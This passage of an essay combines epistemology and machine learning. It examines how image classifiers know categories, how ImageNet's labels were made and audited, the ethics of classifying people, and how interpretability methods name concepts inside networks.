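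Rejecting the foreign note takes a different ability from knowing how reliable one's judgments are. The well-calibrated network has something like the second ability when it sorts cats and dogs, but it could still put every fox with the cats. A network with outputs for fifty kinds of animal might reject nearly every fox even if its confidence percentages were far too high. Rejecting things that don't belong seems to be part of knowing a category. An accurate sense of one's own reliability is more like what Sosa calls reflective knowledge, which many people who know cats well lack.

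On the other hand, a woman who grew up on an island where the only furry animals were cats and dogs might call the first fox she saw a cat. It would be harsh to say that she had never known what a cat was, and on Goldman's account her earlier beliefs about cats were knowledge, because foxes weren't a relevant alternative on the island. But she would probably also say that the fox was a very odd cat. If she noticed nothing strange about it, then or later, it would be reasonable to suspect that she had only ever known how to tell cats from dogs. The plain two-way network has no way to register that a cat is odd except a lower percentage, which means only that the cat is more like a dog.

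### What the labels do to the features

In the fox calculation, the engineer added an output and left the rest of the network unchanged. In practice, she would probably also train the network further on labelled foxes, which could change its features and its cat scores. The set of labels affects what a classifier learns as well as what its answers mean.

Something similar happens in people. In a 2016 brain-imaging study by Mack, Love and Preston, volunteers learned by trial and error to sort pictures of beetles into two categories and, once they had mastered the labels, learned a second way of dividing the same beetles. *A deep learning account of how language affects thought* (2021) describes how the researchers fitted a computer model of category learning to the volunteers' answers. The model grouped the beetles very differently under the two schemes, and the similarities between its groups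 matched patterns of activity in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. The pictures stayed the same, so the labels must account for much of the change. It doesn't follow that the beetles looked different to the volunteers, and psychologists still disagree about whether labels affect perception.

The 2021 paper then tests the idea in neural networks, using photographs from ImageNet. Each network's first layers had been trained on unlabelled photographs and were kept fixed. A later layer had to produce numbers close to those representing the meaning of the object's name, which were derived from how people use the word in texts. It also had to supply the information for choosing a label. The researchers varied the weight given to labelling from zero to ten times a standard value.

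When the networks chose among all 1,000 ImageNet labels, the categories moved further apart in this layer as labelling counted for more. The researchers then replaced the separate labels in one group with a single broad label, so that the thunder snake and the mud turtle both became "reptile". They did this for reptiles, amphibians, primates, birds and dogs, training 40 networks in all. The merged categories moved closer together relative to other categories, though the effect reversed slightly when labelling counted for most.

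The direction of these changes is expected, because keeping a Chihuahua and a beagle apart does not lower the labelling penalty when "dog" is the right answer for both. The experiment is still useful because earlier models of this effect used hand-designed artificial categories, while these networks learned from ordinary photographs. It is weaker evidence about the cat-and-dog network, whose layers have only the labels to fit and no word meanings to counteract them. Breeds that move closer together can also still be distinguishable. Networks that learned only to name scenes developed units for beds, so a network that has learned only the word "dog" may well keep some of the differences between breeds.

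The paper suggests that the effect doesn't require words, because any decision that treats things alike should produce it. A rabbit that runs from both foxes and dogs might come to represent them as more similar than it otherwise would. If a householder trains the network for use in her garden, with one label for her cat and another for both foxes and dogs, it should learn to tell foxes from cats but may become worse at telling foxes from dogs.

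## Who decides that a label is correct

Nobody can know that a picture shows a cat unless it does show one. Engineers can't check thousands of test pictures again themselves, so they count how often the classifier's answer matches a label somebody assigned earlier. Suppose 5 of every 100 labels in a cat-and-dog test are wrong. A classifier that is right about every animal then scores 95 per cent, while one that matches every label, including the wrong ones, scores 100. A reliabilist who rates the classifier by its test score is therefore also relying on the labellers' accuracy.

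### How ImageNet got its labels

ImageNet's categories come from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets in a hierarchy, so that a husky is a working dog and a working dog is a dog. To find pictures for each set, Deng, Dong and colleagues entered its words into several image search engines, along with translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian (*ImageNet*, 2009). Only about one result in ten showed the right thing, so the team hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to pick out the good ones. About 49,000 workers from 167 countries took part, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021).

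The workers read a category's definition, looked at a batch of pictures and marked those that contained an example of the category. The team accepted a picture if enough workers said yes, and the number required depended on the category. Two votes for and one against made it 85 per cent likely that a picture showed a cat, but only 68 per cent likely that it showed a Burmese cat. In one example, six workers judged three possible Burmese cats. They all accepted one, but split four to two on another and three to three on the last.

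A separate group checked a sample of the mammal and vehicle categories and found 99.7 per cent of the labels correct. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) predicts similar accuracy for the widely used set of 1,000 categories it describes, because the procedure was the same.

As *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out, the workers only validated labels that someone else had proposed. They were asked "Is there a quill in this picture?" rather than "What is in this picture?", so a label could pass because nobody had offered a better one, a weakness that voting can't remove. In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues found a feather boa labelled "quill" and a school bus labelled "passenger car".

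### Twelve true answers, one permitted

One ImageNet picture has the label "computer mouse". Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, list eleven other ImageNet categories that the picture shows: computer keyboard, space bar, monitor, screen, notebook, laptop, desktop computer, desk, iPod, website and printer. A classifier that answers "printer" is right about the picture, but the test counts it as wrong. If the classifier picked one of the twelve true answers at random, it would match the label about 8 per cent of the time.

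Beyer and colleagues tried to fix this by allowing several labels per picture in the set of 50,000 that researchers normally use for testing. Six classifiers proposed labels for each picture, and where all six agreed with the original label, the team kept it. For the other 24,889 pictures, five people judged the proposed labels, up to eight at a time. The team ended up with 57,553 labels for 46,837 pictures and dropped the other 3,163, which had no acceptable label left.

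Beyer and colleagues then looked at cases where a classifier's prediction differed from the original label and the new labels matched only one of the two. For the older classifiers, the new labels usually matched the original label, but for the best recent ones, they usually matched the classifier's prediction.

The team also found that more than three quarters of the pictures that show a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Someone who named a true category at random would match the original label "desktop computer" about 30 per cent of the time, but two of the best classifiers matched it 71 per cent of the time. The team concludes that the classifiers had learned patterns in how ImageNet was labelled. Another possible explanation is that the computer was often the main thing in the picture and the classifiers picked it for that reason. But if the team is right, part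 of what such a classifier has learned is how to predict a label, which isn't the same as knowing what the picture shows.

### What the audits counted

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for wrong labels in ten collections of images, texts and sounds. They used a classifier's predicted probabilities to flag suspicious labels, then showed each flagged example to five workers. In ImageNet's 50,000 test pictures, the software flagged 5,440 labels, and the workers did not confirm 2,916 of them, or 5.83 per cent of all the test labels. The estimated average error rate over the ten collections was at least 3.3 per cent.

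In 597 of the 2,916 pictures, most workers saw both the labelled thing and the one the software had suggested, so the original label was true but incomplete. But nobody checked the labels the software had not flagged, so the audit could easily have missed other mistakes.

In the largest audit so far, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues trained seven people to relabel all 50,000 pictures and draw a box around each object. They found about 12 per cent of the original labels wrong, including those on the 3.8 per cent of pictures that show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. A third of the pictures needed more than one label, whereas earlier audits had put that share between 11 and 22 per cent.

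Part of this last difference comes from how hard people looked. The seven annotators began by labelling every object they could find, including some that covered only a few dozen pixels. The team later told them to label only what stands out at first sight, because otherwise the labels depended on each person's patience. So even the number of correct answers for a picture depends partly on the rule annotators are given.

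The new labels raised the score of GPT-5.4, a general model from OpenAI that accepts images, from 72.5 to 77.6 per cent. EVA-02, which had trained on ImageNet's own labels, stayed far ahead at about 91 per cent. But on pictures with one correct label whose ImageNet label was wrong, EVA-02 was right 36 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 46 per cent. EVA-02 had probably learned some of ImageNet's mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues had similarly found that larger networks repeated the wrong labels more often than small ones did, although correcting the labels didn't change the overall ranking of the networks they compared.

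Wrong labels are especially common in collections of pictures that classifiers get wrong. A classifier may fail on a picture because the picture is hard or because its label is wrong, so a collection of failures includes both kinds. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that 36 per cent of the pictures in one such collection, ImageNet-Hard, have a wrong label. Correcting for mistakes by the judges who helped with the count raises the estimate to 44 per cent, but that figure is much less certain.

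### Facts to find and rules to make

Relabelling doesn't always bring agreement. Kisel and colleagues compared four earlier audits and found that about 57 per cent of ImageNet's test pictures had been checked in more than one of them. Those audits agreed on only 33 per cent of all the test pictures.

Some of these disputes can be settled by checking the facts. ImageNet labelled a photograph of one snake "Saharan horned viper", a species that looks just like the American sidewinder to most people. Volkov and colleagues traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah and changed the label to "sidewinder". Before that change, a classifier that correctly labelled the snake a sidewinder would have been marked wrong.

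Further investigation could not settle whether a computer is a laptop or a notebook, because WordNet defines a laptop as a portable computer small enough to use in your lap and a notebook as a small compact portable computer. When Kisel and colleagues tested an OpenCLIP model on pictures labelled "laptop", it classified 36 per cent of them as laptops and 45 per cent as notebooks. It would be pointless to ask which of these answers were knowledge. Volkov and colleagues accept either label as correct.

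The labelers also had to decide whether a toy gun is a gun. They labeled it as one, with a note that it's a "rendition", and by the same rule an artificial tabby counts as a tabby cat. That rule is sensible for ImageNet but bad for a classifier that controls a cat flap, which should open only for real cats.

WordNet defines a "tiger cat" as a cat with a striped coat, but the pictures in that category show striped domestic cats, small wild cats from Central and South America, and tigers. The OpenCLIP model matched 57 per cent of the training pictures with "tabby", 24 per cent with "tiger" and only 7 per cent with "tiger cat". Kisel and colleagues think that about a quarter of the pictures show tigers. A classifier trained on them may label a tiger as a tiger cat, and a test with the same mistakes will count that as correct.

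Volkov and colleagues would rather rename a category to fit its pictures than throw the pictures away. One category was supposed to contain ears of grain, but nearly all its pictures show maize, so renaming it makes nearly all its labels true. This works because the maize pictures have something in common. A single name for tabbies, ocelots and tigers would also make their labels true, but few people would have a use for that category.

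### Labels for people

The full ImageNet had 2,832 categories of person, which Kate Crawford, who studies the politics of AI, criticised in *Atlas of AI* (2021). Some were insults, and others described things that a camera can't record, such as "debtor", "boss" and "colour-blind person". Assistant and associate professors had separate categories, although rank isn't visible in a face. *Ethics and AI Classification* (Brown, 2025) reports that after an art project let people upload their own photographs to see how they would be classified, ImageNet's creators asked twelve graduate students to flag offensive or sensitive categories, and removed about 56 per cent of the person categories.

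The team's own paper, *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019), went further and concluded that at most 158 of the 2,832 categories of people were suitable for visual recognition. The popular set of 1,000 categories kept its three kinds of person: bridegroom, ballplayer and scuba diver.

"Debtor" has a different fault from "tiger cat". A bank could accurately label a man as a debtor, but what makes the label true isn't in the picture. A classifier trained on accurate labels would have to rely on whatever happened to go with debt in the training pictures, perhaps cheap shoes. "Bridegroom" is in between. A dark suit with a flower in the buttonhole is decent evidence, but a man is a bridegroom because of a wedding, and an actor could wear the same suit.

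### Gender and a person's own account

Several companies have sold programs that label a face "male" or "female". In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that such programs were wrong on up to 34.7 per cent of dark-skinned women but only 0.8 per cent of light-skinned men. Engineers could reduce that gap with a better selection of training photographs.

In 2019, Morgan Klaus Scheuerman and colleagues published a test of services from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft. As *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) reports, they used photographs grouped by hashtags for gender and measured how often each service's label matched the hashtag. The services did consistently worse on transgender people. They never gave a matching label for non-binary people, who don't describe themselves as simply men or women, and more photographs wouldn't solve this problem because neither of the two labels could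 match.

This test counts a label as correct if it matches what the person in the photograph says about themselves. If five paid workers agree that a photograph shows a woman, and the person in it says that he is a man, all five are mistaken by this standard. Someone who thinks gender depends on biological sex would use a different standard, but a photograph of a face doesn't establish the person's sex either.

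People guess strangers' gender from their looks every day and are usually right, so a reliabilist could allow that a gender classifier sometimes knows. But its mistakes fall mainly on the same people each time, and a closer look at the picture would not correct them. Accuracy isn't the only concern. *Much Ado About Gender* (2023) reports that transgender people feel harmed when a machine assigns them a gender without asking. *Fairness through Feedback* stresses that gender is for people to determine themselves, and criticises earlier remedies for neglecting how people deal with the system that classifies them.

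Adding a third gender label may change very little. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) describes a vision-language model that could choose "nonbinary" as well as "female", "male" and "unclear". It chose "nonbinary" for 332 of 5,675,715 figures, or about one in 17,000. Image generators had made the pictures, so there were no real people to say what their gender was, and there is no correct count to compare the 332 with.

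*Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025) found that programs with the broader task of labelling images also treated gender as binary. They gave the label "sexy" only to pictures that a gender classifier had labelled female. Labels about looks went mostly to women, while labels about education went to men.

### Crawford's objection to all categories

Deleting the worst categories doesn't satisfy Crawford, who writes that there are no neutral categories in ImageNet. Brown finds five arguments in Crawford's chapter on classification and thinks Crawford never quite decides whether the problem has a solution.

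Three of the arguments allow that a label could be correct. The most hopeful is that a better-funded team could keep revising the categories until they were fair. A less hopeful one is that the bias comes from society, so the labels can improve only as society does. The third is that people are not things, so ImageNet could keep sorting objects such as teapots if it left people out or treated them quite differently.

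The other two arguments would apply to any revision. According to the argument from power, which Brown thinks Crawford defends most strongly, dividing things into categories is always an exercise of power, so a list of ten genders is open to the same objection as a list of two. In the last argument, which concerns what Crawford calls a technical worldview, people distort a thing when they turn it into data, because they take it out of its surroundings and replace its qualities with quantities. Collecting more data would only repeat the distortion.

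Neither of these shows that a label is false. A government register of people's religions could be accurate in every entry, and that accuracy could make it more dangerous. As for the distortion, "cat" leaves out nearly everything about the tabby on the windowsill, including that she is asleep, but leaving things out isn't a mistake. Brown's own list of arguments, for example, is useful even though he admits in a footnote that other readers might count more or fewer than five.

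Crawford makes a stronger objection with the artist Trevor Paglen. They say that training collections assume that concepts such as "corn", "gender" and "losers" are fixed and universal, and that all the examples of a concept share some essence that shows in pictures. If the examples shared no essence, the labels would be worse than incomplete. The objection seems right about losers, but much less obviously right about corn or cats.

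### Whether nature draws a line around cats

Philosophers call a category a natural kind if its members belong together whatever anyone thinks about them. Locke thought that nature makes things alike in various ways, but that people decide where one sort ends and another begins. Kripke argued instead that an animal that looked exactly like a tiger but had the insides of a reptile would not be a tiger, and that everyone who called it one would be wrong. On his view, the tigers in the "tiger cat" category are not domestic cats, however Mechanical Turk workers vote.

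Kripke's view suits gold better than cats, because all gold has the same atomic number, while the members of a species vary and the species itself changes over time. The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed a looser account that fits living things, in which a kind is a cluster of properties that keep occurring together because something holds them together. For cats, this is mainly common descent and interbreeding, so people who learn that lilies have poisoned some cats can expect lilies to poison others. Facts about a few debtors don't support similar predictions about other debtors, except about their finances.

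Such a cluster can have blurred edges, so two animal shelters could reasonably list wildcat hybrids differently. But that doesn't make the rest of the category a matter of choice, and neither shelter could reasonably list a tabby as a dog.

People also choose which groupings to use. John Dupré pointed out that botanists put onions and garlic in the lily family, which no florist would do, and he held that both ways of sorting plants follow real similarities. A zoologist likewise counts lions as cats, while a pet owner doesn't. Crawford is therefore right about a good deal, since the many dog breeds in ImageNet reflect what interested somebody, and breeders wrote the standard that a Burmese cat has to meet. But it doesn't follow that people invented the difference between cats and dogs.

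In *Classification, Slippage, Failure and Discovery* (2021), the artist Marc Böhlen describes a network that had trained on plants in the forests of Bali and also recognised bamboo on building sites and dragon fruit at markets. Another network trained on photographs from one grocery shop in New York State and was right on roughly 90 per cent of pictures from two other shops, but it did much worse on drinks and canned goods. The shops stocked different sizes and arranged them differently, partly because some had richer customers. Böhlen says that one shop's canned goods are not another's. More exactly, they are all canned goods but look different, because shopkeepers decide how a shelf looks, while bamboo grows much the same way everywhere. The two networks had different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

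The philosopher Ian Hacking observed that people, unlike a tabby labeled a tiger cat, can find out how others classify them and change in response, and then the category may change too. A man who learns that a program has labeled him a loser, or a woman, may argue, dress differently or stay away from the camera, which will change the next set of training pictures.

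## Finding and naming concepts inside a network

People name a classifier's outputs but not the thousands of units between its input and those outputs. To find out whether a cat-and-dog network has a part for pointy ears, someone must first find the part and then decide what to call it. Heat maps help little because they show where in a picture something mattered but not what it was. Concept-based explanations match parts of a network, or combinations of parts, with things people can name. Researchers who use them call anything people can point out in a picture a "concept", from the colour red to a kitchen, which is a much looser use of the word than Evans or Fodor would allow.

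### Measuring an overlap

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared single units with a collection of pictures in which people had marked and named more than a thousand colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. For each picture, a unit in a convolutional network produces a coarse grid of activity, with one value for each position. The software runs all the pictures through the trained network and finds the level that the unit's activity exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions. It then enlarges each grid to the size of the picture and marks the places above that level. Finally, it compares the marked places with the regions that people labelled:

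$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Here $M_k(x)$ is the region that unit $k$ marks in picture $x$, $L_c(x)$ is the region people labelled $c$, and the bars denote the number of pixels in a region. The abbreviation stands for "intersection over union". If a unit marks 600 pixels, cats' heads cover 1,000, and 400 pixels belong to both regions, the two regions together cover 1,200 pixels and the score is 400/1,200, or about 0.33. The team counted a unit as a detector for every concept on which it scored above 0.04, and named it after the concept with the highest score.

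Paid raters checked the names that the software gave to units in AlexNet, an early convolutional network trained in this case to recognize scenes. For 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer, raters agreed with a description that a person had written. For those 194 units, they accepted the software's name 71 per cent of the time, while a second group accepted the human descriptions 91 per cent of the time. In the first layer, raters accepted only 37 per cent of the software's names.

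### Pictures made to excite a unit

Network dissection can only give a unit a name from its list. Chris Olah and colleagues used a method without a list in 2017, called feature visualisation or activation maximisation. The software starts with random noise and calculates how a change to each pixel would affect the unit's activity. It shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the activity, and repeats this many times. This reverses ordinary training, since the weights stay fixed and the picture changes:

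$$x^* = \arg\max_x a_k(x)$$

The result $x^*$ is the picture that produces the highest activity $a_k$ in unit $k$ that the search could find. An unrestricted search tends to produce something like an adversarial example, so researchers add conditions that favour natural-looking pictures. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, points out that these conditions can affect what appears in the picture.

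Freiesleben reprints three pictures that the method produced for one unit, from slightly different starting points and settings. People can see cats' heads, the fronts of cars and the bodies of bees in them. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. Freiesleben doubts that the pictures establish this, because they are ambiguous and don't look like photographs, and people who expect to see familiar things in them probably will.

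### A direction for "striped"

A third method, which Been Kim and colleagues published in 2018, doesn't require one unit to stand for one thing. An engineer might use it to find out whether stripes affect the zebra score in a network that recognizes animals. She collects pictures of striped things and a second set of random pictures, runs both sets through the network, and records the activity of every unit in one layer. Each picture becomes a point in a space with one dimension per unit. A simple classifier then finds a flat boundary between the striped points and the others. The direction perpendicular to this boundary, towards the striped side, is the concept activation vector for "striped".

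She can now calculate, for each photograph of a zebra, whether a small step in that direction would raise the zebra score:

$$D(x) = \nabla s\big(f(x)\big) \cdot v$$

Here $f(x)$ is the layer's activity for picture $x$, $s$ is the zebra score that activity produces, and $v$ is the vector. The method's measure is the share of zebra photographs for which $D(x)$ is positive. If the step would raise the score for 90 of 100 photographs, the measure is 0.9. A step along a direction found from two sets of random pictures would also raise the score for some zebra photographs, so 0.9 is meaningful only if such directions usually give a clearly different figure.

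Freiesleben reports that Kim and colleagues found that colours such as red affected how a network recognized fire engines, and that another network associated aprons with women. Räz adds that the simple classifiers separated colours well in early layers, but did better on race and gender in later ones. A positive $D(x)$ shows that the zebra score is sensitive to the direction, but not that stripes are what normally moves the network's activity that way.

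### Separating mixed units

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that redescribes the activity of a layer. It usually has more features than the layer has units, but training allows only a few to be active for any one picture. It also has to reconstruct the original activity from these few. Training lowers the sum of two penalties:

$$\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The layer's activity is $a$, the reconstruction is $\hat{a}$, and the $z_i$ are the strengths of the new features. The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily the features' activity counts against the accuracy of the reconstruction.

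A layer with only two units shows why this method can separate concepts that share a unit. Suppose cats activate the first unit, cars activate the second, and bees activate both at 0.7. The first unit then responds to both cats and bees. Describing a bee as part cat and part car takes two features at 0.7, which add 1.4 to the sum in the second penalty. If all features have the same standard length, a third feature for exactly this mixture can describe the bee by itself at a strength of about 1. This adds less to the penalty, so training favours the third feature. Someone still has to look at the pictures that activate it and name it "bee".

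### SemanticLens

In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) use a vision-language model, such as CLIP, to name a network's units. For each unit, their software collects the 30 or so pictures that activate it most and crops each one to the part that most activated the unit. The vision-language model turns each crop into a list of numbers, called a vector, and the software averages these vectors. The model also turns text into vectors, so the software can compare the unit's average with each name on a list, using the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It leaves the unit unnamed if no name matches better than an empty text does.

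In a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, more than a hundred units matched the word "dog". No unit matched Angus or Hereford, two breeds of cattle. The units that contributed to the label "ox" included some for curved horns, but also some for carts, palm trees and Indian people, since many of the photographs show farmers working with the animals. To test this, researchers generated pictures of carts, palm trees and Indian people without an ox. When a picture contained all three, "ox" was among the network's five highest-scoring labels more than half the time. All 26 of the other labels they examined also relied partly on something in the background or otherwise irrelevant, such as snow for "shovel" or a child for "screwdriver".

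Researchers can also use the method's measures to compare networks. Training with a penalty on activity, similar to the one in a sparse autoencoder, made units more specific and less mixed. In studies with more than 218 paid participants, the measures had correlations above 0.74 with people's judgments, such as whether a unit's pictures had a clear common theme. That supports the measures of clarity, but a set of pictures can have an obvious theme that isn't what the unit responds to.

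### Active at the right time, and needed

Freiesleben sets two conditions for a part of a model to represent a concept. The part must become active when the model receives instances of the concept (coactivation), and removing or changing the part must remove or change the concept's functional role in the prediction. For example, a part that represents addition must be active whenever the network adds, and without it the network must fail at sums it could do before. The second condition is close to Davies's demand for a common cause behind a group of answers.

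He thinks the evidence from network dissection is weak on coactivation. Even the best examples that Bau and colleagues show have an overlap of only about 0.30. In a ResNet, the best-performing type of network, a small fraction of units had an overlap above 0.04 with any concept, and about a quarter of the labelled concepts matched any unit. Thirty-seven units matched "airplane".

A threshold of 0.04 is low, since two regions of the same size reach it when only about 8 per cent of each lies inside the other. But a unit that is active only on cats' noses would also score low for "cat", even though its region lies entirely inside the cats, because a nose is a small part of the animal. A unit with no connection to cats would average roughly 0.005 at most, since it marks only 0.5 per cent of positions, though choosing the best of a thousand names raises the expected score somewhat. The low scores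 are therefore better evidence that the names fit loosely than that the matches are accidental.

Bau and colleagues also tested directly whether single units match nameable concepts by chance. They replaced the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them, using a rotation that loses no information. The mixtures matched 80 per cent fewer different concepts than the original units, so training does tend to line up single units with things people can name.

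Testing whether a network uses a unit named "airplane" to recognize anything requires a different experiment from those in *Network Dissection*. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) describes switching off one unit at a time and measuring the loss of accuracy, overall and for each category. Freiesleben reports that the overall loss was small and that the loss for a category averaged around 8 per cent, with one extreme case of 50 per cent. He infers that removing all 37 airplane units from a ResNet would probably make it only slightly worse at recognizing aeroplanes.

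The small overall loss is unsurprising because it is averaged over the categories. With 365 kinds of scene, if removing a unit lowered accuracy on one of them by 50 points, the average would fall by only 0.14. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) also casts doubt on Freiesleben's guess about removing many units together. It reports a network that told ski resorts from other scenes with 81.4 per cent accuracy. Removing the four units most important to this task, out of 512, lowered that to 64.0 per cent, and removing 20 lowered it to 53.5, where guessing would give 50. Removing those 20 lowered accuracy over all the scene categories only from 53.3 to 52.6 per cent. On average across categories, removing the 20 units most important to a category lowered accuracy for it to 53.0 per cent, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

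A small group of units can thus be nearly indispensable for one answer. But the experimenters chose these 20 units for their effect on the answer, not because they responded to snow or ski lifts. The result shows that the group helps the network recognize ski resorts, but not which named concept it contributes.

Dreyer and colleagues had less success removing units by name from a network that sorted photographs of skin into melanoma, a dangerous cancer, and other conditions. Using SemanticLens, they found units for sticking plasters, rulers and reddened skin, none of which should affect a diagnosis. Removing 40 such units out of 512 slightly improved accuracy on clean photographs, but a reddish tint still lowered accuracy by more than 20 points on pictures without melanoma. The network's sensitivity to redness evidently did not come only from the units with that name. Retraining the network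 on pictures with these distractions added worked much better.

### Concepts spread over many units

One can reply that looking for a concept in a single unit was a mistake from the start, and Freiesleben largely agrees. He thinks networks probably learn some human concepts, partly because engineers can reuse the networks' features for new tasks, and doubts only that single units store these concepts.

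The rotation experiment supports both this reply and the original claim about units. If the next layer first undoes the rotation, the network gives the same answers as before, although far fewer of its units match anything. It therefore still has any knowledge of lamps or windows that it had before the rotation. Ordinary changes to training can have a similar effect. A version of AlexNet with batch normalisation, a technique that rescales activity inside the network, had far fewer named units but classified 50.5 per cent of test pictures correctly, compared with 50.0 per cent for ordinary versions. Freiesleben also cites experiments by Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos in which discouraging units from specialising in particular categories could improve accuracy.

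Freiesleben's definition allows a "part" to be a combination of smaller parts, so a direction such as the one for "striped" could represent a concept if it passed both tests. Concepts may even extend over several layers. Räz sees indirect evidence of this in an experiment on reusing trained networks, in which keeping only some of the middle layers worked worse than keeping all of them.

Allowing combinations of units also makes it much easier to find a match by accident. In a layer with 4,096 units, a flat boundary can almost always separate 50 pictures from 50 others, however they are divided, because there are so many dimensions and so few points. An engineer could therefore get a perfect "striped" detector from a layer that carries no information about stripes. She has to test the detector on new pictures, then change the layer's activity along the detector's direction to see whether the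 network's answers change.

### One set of striped pictures

Even a direction that passes those tests may have the wrong name. Räz distinguishes a concept's extension, the things it applies to, from its meaning, which includes relations such as a cat being an animal. A set of example pictures includes only part of an extension, and many concepts can share that part.

The engineer's striped pictures might show a zebra, a deckchair, a barcode, a rugby shirt and a tiger, and her random pictures a lake, a face and a teapot. "Striped" separates the two sets. So do "has long parallel edges", "changes sharply between light and dark" and "has a pattern that repeats". If she adds a chessboard to the pictures without stripes, she rules out the last two, but the parallel edges remain. A row of books on a shelf has those, and people may disagree about whether it is striped. However many pictures she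 adds, some further description will fit them all. (The disjunction problem arises in much the same way, for what an output refers to.)

A zebra score of 0.9 for "striped" could come from a network that responds to sharp changes between light and dark, and would respond just as strongly to a spotted animal. Testing it on photographs edited to give zebras black spots would help show whether it responds to stripes or to contrast. The network also may not group all plainly striped pictures together. Dreyer and colleagues note that the stripes of a zebra and of a fish called the striped boarfish have similar meanings, but could play very different roles in a model that has to tell the two animals apart.

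Network dissection is open to the same objection. Bau and colleagues show a unit that their software named "crosswalk" and a person named "horizontal lines". Both names fit the pictures that activated it. Räz gives the example of a region where people see an aeroplane but a network may have picked up only a shiny tube with horizontal bars. He connects this with the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's argument that the best explanation on a list may only be the best of a bad lot. The software may choose "airplane" only because "shiny tube" isn't on its list.

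Räz still thinks the methods have found something. A network trained to recognize airfields and hangars developed a unit for aeroplanes, which suggests that it learned a relation between categories as well as a list of examples. He recommends combining several methods to make the names more reliable, since one that generates pictures and one that collects examples are unlikely to fail in the same way. He also suggests using artificial image collections in which engineers control and label the parts and textures as well as the animals.

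Combining methods should help with faults in the search, but it helps less with the names, because people with much the same vocabulary name what every search finds. If a generated picture and a set of collected photographs both look striped to the same engineer, they may also share a sharp contrast that she didn't think to mention.

### Five people name the same birds

Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018) found in *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* that people who look at the same evidence don't always choose the same name. They used a network that recognized 200 bird species and studied 12 of them. Because one of the network's layers had 4,096 units, they attached a small network that reproduced the score for each species from only five features, with almost no change in accuracy. They then made about 1,500 heat maps for the features that contributed most to each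 answer.

Five people sorted these maps into groups and named each group using any words they liked. They could leave out a map if it made no sense to them. For most species, they left out roughly 20 to 40 per cent of the maps, often because the bright area lay on the edge of the picture or on the background. They largely agreed about which maps to leave out.

To compare two people's groupings, the researchers paired each group one person had made with the other person's most similar group. On average, 78 per cent of the maps that both had named fell into paired groups, but the names meant the same thing for only 57 per cent of the maps in those groups, even though "beak" and "nose" counted as the same. When the researchers also accepted pairs in which one name included the other, such as "wing" and "wing and eye", the figure rose to 98 per cent. One person's "eye" covered some of the maps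 that another called "head and wing".

These figures are encouraging for rough descriptions, though they come from only five people. They give less support for treating the names as a list of the network's concepts, because people put the maps from one feature into several groups, and the most common group for each feature covered only about half of its maps.

Agreement between people also wouldn't show that they had found what the network uses. In one person's naming, the single word "eye" explained 88 per cent of the answers for the black-capped vireo. This bird has white markings round its eyes. A map that is brightest there looks the same whether the network responds to the eye, the markings or the contrast between white and black feathers.

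### A dog that looks like a mop

In all of these methods, the names come from people. Bau and colleagues took theirs from labels people had given to pictures, the engineer chose her striped examples, and viewers decide whether a generated picture shows a cat. SemanticLens names units automatically, but it relies on CLIP, which learned to connect words with pictures from texts that people wrote. If a network grouped things in a way that no language has a word for, these methods would give that grouping the nearest available word, or none.

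Dreyer and colleagues compared two ResNet50 networks. One had a unit that it used to recognize both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a white, mop-like coat. Software that names a unit with the nearest word on its list might have mislabeled this as a dog unit if the list included "dog" but not "mop". The other network, which had trained for longer, had a unit for the Komondor alone. Both networks can label the dog correctly, even though the first network's unit doesn't distinguish it from a mop.

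So a match between a unit and a human word doesn't by itself show that the network uses the same categories as people, but it does support narrower claims. An engineer can establish that part of the network responds to mop-like texture far more than chance would predict, and that removing that part lowers the score for the Komondor. She can also find out that the network relies on palm trees to identify an ox, which is often the kind of thing she wanted to know. In each case she can use the name to predict how the network will respond to new pictures or to a change in its parts, and a wrong prediction is evidence against the name.

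Comparing how the network and people categorize images requires pictures near a category's boundary. For a unit named "cat", useful pictures would include a lion, a china cat and a fox at dusk, which people distinguish from a tabby for different reasons. A thousand more photographs of pet cats would raise confidence in the name without testing where the unit's category ends.

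## Classifiers that give reasons for their answers

A classifier labels a dark photograph from a householder's garden "cat", and she wants to know why. An engineer makes a heat map, which is brightest over the animal's pointed ears, and decides that the label was sensible. The map played no part in the classifier's answer, because it was made hours later.

An explanation can give people evidence that a classifier's answer is well grounded, or it can be the classifier's own reason for the answer. Freiesleben and König similarly distinguish a good reason for a decision from the actual reason.

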